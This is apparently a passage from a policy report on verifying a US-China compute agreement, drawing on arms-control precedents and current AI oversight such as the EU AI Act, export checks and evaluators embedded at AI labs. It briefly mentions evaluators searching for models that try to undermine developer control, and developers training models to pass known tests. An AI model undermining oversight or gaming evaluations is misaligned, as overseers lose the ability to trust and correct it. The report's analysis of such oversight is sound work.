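Having trained staff already made the clearest difference to how soon inspectors began work. The missions that began within weeks of a decision in 2002 and 2013 all used people who had already trained as inspectors. No such group existed for the INF Treaty, but armed forces contain many people who speak the rival's language and can recognise its missiles. There was also a small precedent in the Stockholm Document of 1986, a European agreement on military exercises that allowed four-person teams of officers to inspect large manoeuvres. States made only five such inspections in 1987, and the United States made one, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *A New Treaty, A New Agency*.

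Staff can do little without agreed procedures. The IAEA had a headquarters and employees for years before its members agreed on what inspectors should do. The INF negotiators put the essentials into the protocol, so the technical talks only had to settle details such as call signs and compasses. The Chemical Weapons Convention's negotiators left harder questions to a commission of 162 states that had to decide unanimously, and some of those questions were still unresolved when inspections began. Andersson Sundén and colleagues found that two-party treaties almost always rely on the parties' own inspectors, so the INF Treaty's speed may be easier to repeat between two governments than in a large organisation.

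Exchanging data early looks like the easiest way to save time. INF inspectors worked from a memorandum that listed every declared item and gave the coordinates and a diagram of each site. American officers had visited the US sites to check that the diagrams were accurate. Russia and the United States exchanged site lists for New START long before ratification. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, declarations were due only after entry into force, and most were late. However, a state that exchanges data early reveals where its facilities are, and it gets no inspections in return if the agreement fails.

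Inspectors entered Iraq quickly in 1991 because the ceasefire after the Gulf War required Iraq to accept them, but Iraq did not declare its weapons programmes honestly. In June 1991, Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots when an IAEA team tried to photograph trucks carrying equipment for enriching uranium, and Iraq hid its offensive biological weapons programme until 1995. The United Nations' *Note by the Secretary-General* (1997) sent another report on Iraq's disarmament to the Security Council six and a half years after the original ceasefire resolution. By comparison, the United States and the Soviet Union, which both wanted the INF Treaty to work, finished their baseline inspections in two months.

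Coercion is unlikely to be an option for a compute agreement between the United States and China, because both can veto Security Council resolutions and neither has just lost a war to the other. Their starting conditions would be closer to those of the INF Treaty and New START than to those of Iraq or Syria.

The number of sites affects how long baseline inspections take more than how soon the first visit happens. The INF Treaty limited each side to ten baseline inspections at a time, and 20 American teams had to cover 130 sites in 60 days, or about six or seven sites per team. After this period, the busiest of the treaty, each side could make only 20 short-notice inspections a year, and the quota later fell to ten.

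A compute agreement that covered only the largest data centres might have a similar number of sites to the INF Treaty. Epoch AI's list of 96 data centres accounts for an estimated 46% of the world's AI computing capacity. But the agreement would cover far more objects. The two INF declarations together listed 7,771 items, and a single large data centre can hold more than ten times that many chips.

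Sampling would make that manageable. At the illustrative rate of ten minutes per chip used earlier, an INF-sized team of ten working in pairs could check 300 chips in ten hours, well within the 24 hours the INF protocol allowed. That would give them a 95% chance of detecting a 1% diversion. But if the agreement covered every cluster above 16 H100-equivalents, as in the MIRI draft, there would probably be too many sites for a two-month baseline.

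### The negotiations that are missing

The table includes only agreements that governments concluded, which makes setup look faster than it is. The United States had been proposing on-site inspections to the Soviet Union for more than 30 years before the INF Treaty. Measured from the first of those proposals, the first inspection of a Soviet missile base took more than 30 years instead of seven months.

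Some negotiations never produced inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 still has no inspectorate, and talks on adding one collapsed in 2001. The first nuclear test ban, in 1963, did not cover underground explosions, partly because of a dispute over on-site inspections.

Governments may also sign only when verification is already fairly easy, or change the deal until it is. A ban on a whole class of missiles, like the one in the INF Treaty, is easier to verify than a limit of a few hundred per side. If rivals rushed to sign a compute agreement before writing the inspection protocol, they would lack much of what let INF inspections start quickly. Baker notes that the strongest nuclear verification systems all followed weaker ones. For example, the IAEA inspected research reactors before it covered all of a country's nuclear facilities, and the superpowers opened their intermediate-range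 missile bases to each other before their long-range ones. A compute agreement would have few such predecessors beyond the rules some governments already apply to their own AI companies.

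## Reporting and inspection of AI that governments already require

Existing oversight of AI companies took very different amounts of time to start. Companies voluntarily gave outside testers access to models within one to three months of an agreement or promise, while the European Union (EU) took 26 months from adopting its AI law to using its new powers of investigation. Almost all of these arrangements cover models. American export controls cover chips, but nobody appears to have a general right to enter data centres and count what is there.

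| Arrangement | Adopted or promised | Main duty begins | Outside checks possible from | First known use by early December 2026 | Covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US export controls on AI chips | October 2022 | October 2022 | Already possible | Visits to buyers abroad | Exported chips |
| EU AI Act | June 2024 | August 2025 | August 2026 | Information requests, August 2026 | Models, with a compute threshold |
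| Testing by the US body CAISI | August 2024 | None | August 2024, if the developer agrees | First published test, November 2024 | Models |
| New York's RAISE Act | December 2025 | January 2027 | Not before January 2027 | None | Models, with a compute threshold |
| US executive order 14409 | June 2026 | None | August 2026, if the developer agrees | None made public | Models' cyber capabilities |
| Illinois's SB 315 | July 2026 | 2028, for audits | 2028 | None | Models |
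| Evaluators inside Anthropic | September 2026 | None | October 2026 | Six evaluators given access | Models and safety practices |
| Evaluators inside OpenAI | September 2026 | None | November 2026 | Four pilot projects agreed | Models and safety practices |
| White House accord | September 2026 | 31 December 2026, unenforceable | When companies hire auditors | A meeting to set deadlines | Models |

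### The EU AI Act

The EU adopted the AI Act three years after its executive, the European Commission, proposed it. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

One of those rules resembles the reporting requirement described at the start. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a "systemic risk". Its developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that the model will reach it. A cluster of 100,000 H100s can reach 10²⁵ FLOP in three days, so a developer that notified the Commission only after crossing the threshold could have finished the run long before the deadline. The Commission relies on the developer's own calculation and has no equipment in the data centre to check it.

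Developers of general-purpose models also have to prepare technical documentation. If a model poses a systemic risk, they must test it for weaknesses, report serious incidents and protect it against cyberattacks, as Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) explains. These duties began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until a year later. Developers had longer to comply for models already on the market. Only three weeks before the duties began, the EU published a voluntary code of practice that companies can use to show they comply.

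The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in August 2026. Mätzler, a lawyer who represents model developers in the EU, dates them to 24 August in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and describes the office's approach before August as very cooperative. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives the date as 29 August. Some requests covered safety, security and outside evaluations, and others covered copyright and training data. They went to more than 30 companies, according to a Commission spokesman quoted in TecnoAndroid's *AI Act, la Commissione UE scrive a oltre 30 aziende di IA*. Arab 48 reports that these included Chinese companies and that the Commission was still reviewing the replies in October.

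It is unclear whether the companies had to answer. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but also describes a "simple" version, used for certain AI systems, that a company may ignore, though any reply it sends must not be misleading. The August letters were titled "Simple request for information".

Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026) reports that the Commission can also evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. However, etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reported in September that the Commission was still building secure facilities in which to test the most advanced models itself. The legal power therefore took effect before the facilities were ready, even though the EU had two years to prepare. No Commission evaluation of a model appears to have become public by early December.

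### Checks on exported chips

The United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022. BIS, the export-control agency, already sent officials abroad to check who was using controlled American goods and for what, so the government did not need a new inspectorate. These end-use checks are the closest existing practice to a chip inspection under an international agreement.

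BIS has few people to make site visits. In 2024 it had about a dozen export control officers posted abroad, who had to cover all controlled goods, not only chips. If checking a sample of 300 chips at one site took an officer two weeks, including travel and paperwork, a dozen officers doing nothing else could make about 300 visits a year. That is about three visits a year to each of the 96 data centres on Epoch AI's list, far too few for the largest sites.

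BIS has also done some checks inside China. Under a 2004 understanding between the two governments, China's Ministry of Commerce arranges the visits. After visits stalled, BIS announced in October 2022 that it could put a company on a list of unverified buyers if a government blocked a check on that company for 60 days. After another 60 days, the company could lose all access to controlled American goods. In December 2022, BIS took more than 20 Chinese companies off the list after completing checks on them.

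China had a commercial reason to cooperate, since its companies wanted to keep buying American goods. That incentive would not apply to data centres full of Chinese-made chips. The checks also do not let China inspect American data centres, and a compute agreement would need inspections in both directions. Willingly granted access does not guarantee a sound inspection either, as the alleged replica servers in the Super Micro case suggest.

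### New York and Illinois

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025, and it takes effect in January 2027. It requires developers of the largest models to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents. Like the EU, New York uses a compute threshold to decide which models the law covers, but its threshold is ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP. Illinois's governor signed SB 315 in July 2026, and the audits it requires start in 2028, at least 17 months later.

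Both states regulate companies that are subject to their courts, and they don't have to negotiate over foreign inspectors or secret sites. Their legislators still allowed a year or more between the signing of the laws and the start of the main duties.

### Testing by the US government

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Commerce Department, has tested models under voluntary agreements since August 2024. It announced the first two that month, with Anthropic and OpenAI, according to MeriTalk. In November 2024 it published its first test of a new model, jointly with its British counterpart. In May 2026 it added agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.

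By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, or about two a month since the first agreements, including some of unreleased models. Developers often supply versions with weakened safeguards or none, so that testers can see what a model can do. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities.

Developing new tests can take longer than arranging access. CAISI and the company Scale AI announced a partnership in February 2025, and their first product, a set of 600 chemistry questions, appeared about 20 months later. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that Scale had tried the questions on roughly 30 frontier models. By then, CAISI had become the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI).

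CAISI is small and has become less stable. The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* puts its funding at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. The centre lost two directors in 2026, has no permanent leader and no longer publishes its research. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently become an informal boss to its staff.

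In a separate scheme under executive order 14409 of June 2026, the federal government asks developers for up to 30 days' access to models with advanced cyber capabilities before they release those models to selected partners. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the director of the National Security Agency both sets the classified standard and decides which models meet it, so no outside expert can catch a mistake. The White House finalised its testing framework in August but had not published it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* appeared in September.

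None of this testing would verify a limit on compute. Testers can learn what a model does, but they cannot tell from its answers how many FLOP went into its training. They also cannot tell from testing one model whether the developer has trained another in secret.

### Evaluators inside Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, promised to give independent evaluators access similar to that of its own employees. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, made the same promise on 12 September.

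Anthropic opened its systems to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier models, about a month later. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six people from METR received company computers, office space and access similar to that of Anthropic's risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly without revealing the redacted content.

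These terms took some negotiation, because both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, to protect their trade secrets. Anthropic's other evaluators have less access. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing one chapter of a risk report and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI took about two months, and on 16 November it announced agreements with four research organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Six people from Apollo will work inside OpenAI for four months to look for signs that models try to undermine their developers' control, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's own tests. METR will study OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run.

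ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that these evaluators can see saved model versions, source code, training data and monitoring systems, depending on the project. Auditors who rerun declared workloads would need much of the same material.

The evaluators have less access than employees do. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, said in *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (Boise State Public Radio, 2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed free to talk to employees and none could read the company's internal messages. Apollo's evaluators must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee who is not on an approved list. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet and that it expects to deepen the arrangements. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,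 Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the programme and the choice of evaluators but concludes that the programme falls short of Altman's promise.

As in the fast arms-control cases, the people and working relationships already existed. METR had spent a year reviewing Anthropic's risk reports, and Apollo had tested OpenAI's models before, so neither Anthropic nor OpenAI had to wait for someone to found an organisation or train staff.

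### The White House accord

President Trump and the heads of six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a single page of voluntary commitments, including internal controls on models, a team to check those controls, and independent outside review.

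The signatories had set dates for these commitments by 3 December, when they met members of the administration's AI task force. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), each company is to form its internal team and hire an outside auditor by 31 December. Minimum standards for the controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have a committee of independent board members review compliance by the same date. None of these deadlines had arrived by early December, but some of the work was under way, since OpenAI counts its embedded evaluators towards its commitments.

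The auditors will monitor the safety of models. The published deadlines do not require companies to declare their chips or let anyone measure how the chips are used.

### What an international inspectorate could reuse

The EU's reporting format would save the most drafting. The technical documentation for a general-purpose model must already include the computation used in training and the training time, and inspectors could compare those two figures with a declaration of chips. Suppose a developer reports 5 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 90 days, or 7.8 million seconds. At 40% utilisation an H100 delivers 4 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, so the run needed about

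5 × 10²⁵ ÷ (7.8 × 10⁶ × 4 × 10¹⁴) = 16,000 H100s.

If the developer's declared data centres held only 8,000 chips, either the training report or the chip declaration would need correcting. Comparing the two cannot reveal a training run that the developer never reported.

Export controls provide sales records, inspection procedures and officers who have checked goods in China. The evaluators inside AI companies are a model for managed access to software. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* sets out protocols for working in a secure environment on site, settling disputes, disclosing conflicts of interest and deciding when findings may be published. Negotiators could adapt these.

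Existing staff could fill only a small part of the need for inspectors. If each employee costs $250,000 a year (an illustrative figure), CAISSI's $10 million would pay for 40 people, a fifth as many as the inspectors the United States had for the INF Treaty. CAISSI's staff mainly know how to test models, which would help in judging training records but not in finding swapped servers. There are also few private evaluators, and one of them, METR, is already working at both Anthropic and OpenAI.

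Legal powers would need the most new work. The AI Office can demand documents from any developer that offers a general-purpose model in the EU, including American and Chinese ones, but it has no equivalent power over chips in Nevada or Inner Mongolia. The AI Act also exempts AI systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security, which a rival state would worry about most. Governments would have to pass new laws to let foreign inspectors enter private data centres, select chips at random and attach network taps.

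### Why a rival would want its own evidence

If CAISSI certified to China that no American developer had exceeded an agreed ceiling, China would be relying on an agency of the government whose compliance is in question, and whose staff reportedly answer to the White House. A classified test would be no more convincing, because China could not examine the standard or the result. The United States would have the same reasons to doubt a certificate from a Chinese ministry.

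Private evaluators are more independent of the government, but the companies choose them and limit what they may see. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) lists compute and training information among the commercially sensitive details that the company cannot make public. METR can examine sensitive material inside the company and publish its conclusions, but a foreign government would have to trust those conclusions without seeing the material. Anthropic also withholds model architecture, without which nobody could rerun a training step or regenerate an answer. Companies can also end voluntary access.

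In nuclear inspections, each country keeps its own accounts of nuclear material, and the IAEA checks them independently. A domestic AI regulator could similarly collect declarations, correct clerical errors and make sure companies keep their records, while inspectors from a rival country or an international body drew the samples and examined the chips. The regulator's staff and legal powers would save the inspectors time, and the rival would not have to trust the regulator's conclusions.

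## Institutional choices that decide speed and reliability

The inspectors who check a domestic regulator's work could work for the rival government, an existing international organisation or a new one. That choice affects how soon inspections begin and how much each side trusts the results. Inspectors also need a legal right of entry, adequate pay, a rule for ordering visits and a procedure for handling suspicious results.

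### Who employs the inspectors

Researchers analysed a database of arms-control agreements from 1959 to 2015 at a two-day event organised by Uppsala University in April 2026. Andersson Sundén and colleagues examined 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties. An institution supplied the inspectors for 47.4% of the multilateral mechanisms but only 4.9% of the bilateral ones. In the rest, the parties inspected each other. In *Who Watches?*, Chennery, Rakhmatulla and colleagues split the multilateral figure between bodies that the treaty created (26%) and existing outside bodies (21%).

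Institutional inspectors used remote monitoring at eight to nine times the rate of the parties' own inspectors. Andersson Sundén and colleagues attribute the difference to investment in permanent equipment such as the IAEA's cameras and seals. Remote monitoring matters for compute because a large cluster can finish a forbidden run between visits.

These figures are only associations. Multilateral treaties also differ from bilateral ones in their subjects and politics, so an international body would not necessarily monitor a compute agreement better. The counts are also small, since 4.9% of the 61 bilateral mechanisms is three. Several mechanisms can come from one treaty, and the two teams disagree on the number of treaties. Chennery and colleagues count 31 for the same 99 mechanisms.

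In *Trust but Quantify*, a third Uppsala team (Wan, Miars and colleagues, 2026) scored agreements from 0 to 100 on features such as the depth of access and whether inspections start automatically. Three treaties between Washington and Moscow scored highest: START I (59), New START (57) and the INF Treaty (54). The 2015 Iran nuclear deal, which relied on the IAEA, scored 49, and the Biological Weapons Convention scored 19. The team chose the weights itself, so the exact scores mean little. It attributes the high bilateral scores to the two rivals having equal reason to demand strict checks and equal ability to insist on them.

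| Who inspects | Effect on speed | Effect on reliability |
|---|---|---|
| The parties | Fastest, because two governments can reassign their own staff | Access can be deep, but the accused side can call the findings political |
| An existing body | Fast if its mandate and skills already fit | It has a record of independence but little knowledge of AI chips |
| A new body | Slowest, because members must first agree on rules, staff and a budget | Its findings are harder to dismiss, and it can run permanent monitoring |

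Andersson Sundén and colleagues recommend a new body for a multilateral AI treaty and advise against using the IAEA. Chennery and colleagues would start with governments overseeing their own AI laboratories while states prepare an international inspectorate. Domestic oversight would be quicker, but it would not give rival states independent evidence.

*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a compromise for the United States and China. A technical secretariat that both governments control would receive records of chip use, compare them with chip inventories and request access when something looks wrong. The two governments could send their own inspectors at first and let the secretariat take over permanent monitoring as it hires staff. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (Baker, 2023) supports starting this way, recommending an initial, incomplete system with enough legal authority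 and precedent for governments to close the gaps quickly once they want to.

### Entry to private data centres

Companies own most of the chips that a treaty between governments would cover. Koopmanschap and Barten warn that legal, commercial and sovereignty problems may obstruct verification before technical limits do.

The United States has let a rival's inspectors watch a private company's plant before. Under the INF Treaty, Soviet inspectors monitored a Hercules plant in Utah, while about 30 American inspectors lived beside the Soviet missile factory at Votkinsk for 13 years. But Hercules had little reason to resist, because it made rocket motors for the government. A cloud company has more reason to resist, because it has promised confidentiality to thousands of customers.

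Chemical companies are a closer parallel. Congress passed the law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention in the United States in October 1998, almost 18 months after the convention took effect. If a plant's owner refuses entry, the government must get a warrant. A compute agreement could be delayed as long unless governments pass their access laws before it takes effect. They could also make consent to inspection a condition of buying AI chips, which would cover new data centres without a separate dispute over each one.

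Industry can also stop inspections altogether. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) notes that American pharmaceutical companies lobbied against inspections under the Biological Weapons Convention in the 1990s because they feared losing trade secrets. It therefore proposes inspecting only the largest clusters, and puts trial inspections in the fifth phase of building an international AI agency. Fewer owners would then need persuading, but smaller clusters would go unchecked. That gap is tolerable under a ceiling of 10²⁷ FLOP, but not under the 10²⁴ FLOP ceiling in the MIRI draft.

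In China, the difficulty is that regulators are not independent. *Local detours on a narrow path* argues that they can lack the power or incentives to apply national law consistently, let alone a treaty. Yet the IAEA inspects Chinese nuclear sites alongside two national agencies that belong to Party-led ministries. Foreign inspectors can evidently work with regulators that are not independent, and the results should be reliable as long as the inspectors choose what to check and check it themselves.

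A treaty can also protect monitoring that is done from outside. The Uppsala database contains 17 such clauses, all in bilateral treaties. Ten forbid interference with a rival's satellites and other national technical means, and seven forbid concealment. These clauses need no staff and could apply from the first day. In a compute agreement, they could forbid owners to disguise cooling equipment or move substations indoors.

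### Pay, turnover and money

IAEA and OPCW inspectors earn $80,000–130,000 a year, according to Andersson Sundén and colleagues, while senior engineers working on frontier models may earn $500,000 to $3 million. An inspectorate on the usual international pay scale would therefore struggle to hire such engineers, and hiring would take longer. It could also easily lose them to the companies they inspect, and the inspectors best able to recognise a false training record would be the most likely to leave.

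The pay gap affects only part of the workforce, because inspectors do not need to know how to train a frontier model to count chips or examine seals. Suppose an inspectorate has 200 inspectors, as the United States had for the INF Treaty, and 40 of them are machine-learning engineers. If the engineers earn $500,000 and the others $130,000, salaries come to

40 × $500,000 + 160 × $130,000 = $40.8 million a year.

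Paying everyone $130,000 would save less than $15 million, or about 0.2% of what Colossus 1 cost to build. The main obstacle is persuading member states to pay some inspectors four times as much as others. A cheaper option is to borrow engineers from companies for a year or two, but they might have to judge a past or future employer.

The OPCW limits most staff to seven years, which Andersson Sundén and colleagues say already causes it to lose expertise. An AI inspectorate with 200 inspectors and the same limit would lose about 29 a year even if nobody left early. The rest would need frequent retraining because AI capabilities change substantially every 6 to 24 months, whereas the chemical inspection rules of 1997 still largely work.

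Hiring inspectors before the agreement takes effect saves time but means paying people who cannot yet inspect anything. The OPCW's founders postponed recruitment to avoid that expense. For an AI agreement, early hiring would be worth the money, because a year of salaries for the 200 inspectors costs about $41 million, while a year's delay at the recent growth rate would multiply the stock of untracked computing power by 2.5.

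Member states can also use their contributions to apply pressure, because a government under investigation can pay late. A fee on chip owners would be steadier. The salaries come to about $2 a year for each of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count. Equipment, travel and laboratories would add to that, but even about $20 a year per chip would be trivial compared with the price of an H100.

### Who can order a visit

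Voting rules can decide whether a challenge inspection happens. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the executive council vote within 12 hours to stop it. Under the test-ban treaty, at least 30 of the 51 council members would have to vote in favour, so 22 abstentions could block it. The Chemical Weapons Convention's rule is faster and makes it harder for a suspected state's allies to block an inspection.

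A good voting rule does not help if no state requests an inspection. Andersson Sundén and colleagues observe that formal challenge inspections go unused when the violator has a great power as its patron. The United States and China could each retaliate against an accuser without a patron, and each has partners that host large numbers of chips. Institutions run nine of the 13 challenge mechanisms that Chennery and colleagues identified, but the right to inspect does not make states willing to accuse one another.

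Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose automatic triggers, so that an anomaly in the monitoring data would start an inspection without any state having to make an accusation. Wan and colleagues also argue that triggers and depth of access are the features that matter most when political conditions favour cheating.

An automatic trigger has to produce very few false alarms. If the inspectorate ran one check an hour at each of the 96 data centres on Epoch AI's list, it would run about 841,000 checks a year. With a false-alarm rate of one in 10,000, compliant sites would trigger about 84 inspections a year, more than four times the INF Treaty's early quota of 20. With a rate of one in a million, they would trigger about one. Making the trigger less sensitive would reduce false alarms, but it would also miss smaller violations. Andersson Sundén and colleagues leave the trigger's calibration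 to future work.

### Why more assurance exposes more secrets

Early in 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests. The United States wanted seven. Seismologists could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit to settle the matter would also give the inspectors a chance to spy. Daley points out that the two numbers reflected how much uncertainty each government was willing to accept, not a technical calculation. The governments disagreed on other points too, and the treaty signed later that year did not cover underground tests.

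The technical difference explains little, as an illustrative calculation shows. If 50 suspicious tremors occur in a year and one of them is a secret test, three random inspections have a 6% chance of reaching the test site and seven have a 14% chance. By the deterrence condition given earlier, three are enough to deter a test if the loss from getting caught would be more than about 17 times the gain from testing, and seven are enough if it would be more than about seven times the gain. Whether either number is enough depends on what a government thinks its rival stands to gain and lose, which cannot be determined from seismology.

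Daley, chief AI officer at Western University in Canada, expects the same dispute over compute. To confirm that a training run stayed below a threshold, a verifier might ask how many chips a site has, how they are connected and how busy they are. The answers also reveal how quickly a country could mobilise its computing power, where its bottlenecks are and which sites do military work.

This can produce a vicious circle. A government that fears spying restricts access, which leaves its rival less certain that it is complying. Opponents of the agreement in the rival country use that uncertainty to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks need deeper access, which increases the first government's fear of spying. Better AI can make this worse, because a system that finds violations in monitoring data can also find other secrets there. Governments also have to consider what a rival might learn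 from stored data using the software available in ten years.

Daley uses the history of nuclear verification to show how opponents of an agreement can use a real technical problem. A state can muffle an underground explosion by setting it off in a large cavity. Opponents of a test ban assumed this would be easy and called any remaining possibility of cheating unacceptable. Supporters stressed how hard it would be to build such a cavity in secret. The science limited what each side could plausibly claim, but it did not determine how much risk to accept.

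The argument is persuasive about the direction of these effects but includes no measure of their strength. The INF Treaty and START I combined intrusive inspections with intense rivalry, so the circle does not always prevent agreement. Much depends on whether AI data centres are more like missile silos or biological laboratories. Silos are easy to recognise and separate from civilian industry, while a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or weapons. Daley puts data centres in between because they are large and visible, but the same chips can be used for commercial, scientific and military work.

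### Ways to reveal less

One remedy is to give the verifier only the answer it needs to check compliance with the agreement. Daley calls the general requirement filterability, meaning that the inspected party should be able to check what the verifier collected, kept and passed on. He cites research that measured and reduced leaks in six narrowly defined verification tasks, but cautions that this does not show how well a whole system would withstand a hostile state.

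Harack (2026) notes in *AI Verification* that human inspectors remember whatever they see, whereas both sides can read a program in full beforehand and confirm that it keeps only what it needs. The non-profit OpenMined, the UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic have demonstrated the basic idea by inspecting code together and running it on private data from more than one organisation without revealing the data to one another.

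The demonstration used confidential computing, a commercial technology that protects data while a chip processes it. Harack thinks it is probably adequate for ordinary commercial models, but would not rely on it against a serious attempt by the United States or China to break in. For state secrets, he suggests a secure data centre that both sides oversee, similar in purpose to Cankaya's sealed environment. The centre would also protect the verifier's tests, because a test for knowledge of biological weapons may itself contain dangerous information, and a developer who knew the questions could train a model to pass.

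Sealed evaluation hides what the chips computed but can still reveal when they computed it. If a developer requests a certificate after each training run, the dates of the certificates reveal the pace of its work. To hide that schedule, the sealed system could send a message at the same hour every day, whether or not the site had trained anything, and raise an alarm immediately if it found a violation. Inspectors would still learn the number and location of the chips, because they have to count them.

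Joint testing addresses the political half of the problem. Experts from both sides would test the equipment together before negotiating positions harden, and publish what it can detect, what it leaks and how quickly it gives a warning. Daley models this on the Group of Scientific Experts, which spent two decades testing methods that later became part of the nuclear test-ban treaty's verification system. AI would need much shorter testing cycles. He wants the testers to agree on the threats in advance, disclose their funding, repeat one another's experiments and report margins of error. A trusted panel would keep the most sensitive methods secret so that the tests did not show anyone how to cheat.

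Such tests could save time later because negotiators would start with shared measurements. They also improve reliability if they expose a flaw while engineers can still fix it. But neither side has to accept a risk just because both have measured it, so a government that does not want an agreement can demand more.

### Telling a fault from a violation

In the earlier example of tolerant reruns, an honest data centre fails 1.1 checks a day on average. If these failures occur independently, there will be three or more on about one day in ten, and ten or more on about one day in four million. Three failures in a day therefore call for a routine technical check, and ten call for an immediate investigation.

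A careful cheater would cause only one extra mismatch a day. No single day would look unusual, but after 30 days the total would be about 63 instead of 33. The chance of a total that high without cheating is well under one in 100,000. The verifier therefore needs to keep monthly totals as well as daily ones.

An excess of errors shows that something has changed, but it could be a bad batch of chips or a software update. Investigators could narrow down the cause in stages:

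1. They rerun the disputed job on every computer in the sealed environment. If the computers disagree with one another, the checking equipment is probably at fault.
2. If the computers agree with one another but not with the original record, investigators look for a pattern. Errors from a faulty chip should affect many kinds of work and stop when staff replace it.
3. They examine the records from just before and after the mismatch. A brief fault should leave these intact, while a hidden workload is more likely to leave missing data or unexplained chip time.
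4. Inspectors visit the site, test the suspect chips and check the cables.
5. A panel named in the agreement decides by a fixed deadline whether the cause was a fault or a violation, or remains unknown.

A cheating owner can fake faults, so the agreement should also limit how many unexplained errors the verifier will excuse. An owner who exceeded the limit would have to switch off the affected chips until investigators found the cause.

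Switching the chips off also stops a violator from finishing a run during the five days the MIRI draft allows for clarifying a concern. At Lucid Computing's price of $2–4 per chip-hour, idling 10,000 chips for five days costs $2.4–4.8 million. Parties could agree to compensate owners who are found innocent, which would make a precautionary shutdown easier to accept.

Governments have to settle all of this before the first alarm. Afterwards, each will know which standard of proof favours it, and an accused government can delay by disputing the method instead of the evidence. The INF Treaty offers a better example. Help Net Security's *Proving what a military AI model will do is the real problem* explains that the banned SS-20 missile and the permitted SS-25 had an identical first stage. Inspectors told them apart by measuring neutrons, so they could resolve ambiguous cases without a diplomatic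 argument.

*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) argues that AI has no comparable test for whether a system will cause harm, and that not all experts would accept evidence from current methods of examining a model's internal workings. This is a reason to base the rules on quantities inspectors can measure, such as chips and FLOP. A rule against "dangerous" models would leave the panel to settle a scientific dispute during a political crisis.

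The parties also need to agree on the consequences of a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten cover detection but do not say what should follow it. Daley suggests graduated measures, from extra inspections to suspending access to each other's markets. These would let a government respond to a minor breach that it might otherwise overlook if the only available penalty were withdrawal from the agreement.

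### A US-Chinese research agenda

On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum, which organises dialogues between AI scientists from different countries, published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper starts by turning broad goals into concrete claims that someone can check. For example, "developers train responsibly" is too vague to verify, but "no run at this site exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP" is specific enough.

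Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary approaches to verification, based on oversight, proofs and infrastructure. Of the methods described earlier, inspectors and embedded evaluators fit most naturally under oversight, zero-knowledge proofs under proofs, and network taps and chip security features under infrastructure. Oversight could begin soonest but exposes people to each other's secrets. Proofs would reveal least, though nobody has yet produced one for a full frontier training run.

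They also advise the two countries to develop verification methods through research that both trust. If each side helps to design and attack a device, neither has to rely on the other's account of how it works. The demonstration Cankaya and colleagues propose for their network gateway would suit such a project because it needs only a few engineers and servers, and no access to a working data centre.

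Shih and colleagues say the methods differ in maturity and need more research, testing and consultation with public authorities and industry, so the paper does not offer a system that governments could adopt now. It matters more as a sign that researchers from both countries can agree on what to investigate, although it commits neither government.

IFP, an American think tank, recommends that the United States use its official AI dialogue with China to prepare verification measures.

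### What Washington and Beijing have agreed

Official US-China talks have produced less than the researchers propose. The only previous round, in Geneva in 2024, made no meaningful progress, according to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, and Foreign Ministry officials rather than technical experts led the Chinese delegation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* lists new AI talks among the main results of the presidents' meeting in Beijing in May 2026. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* reports that the two sides agreed on a channel for AI incidents at their September summit in Washington and scheduled a dialogue for November.

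| Subject | Announced so far | Still open |
|---|---|---|
| Incident warnings | A direct channel | What triggers a warning, who staffs the channel, what happens next |
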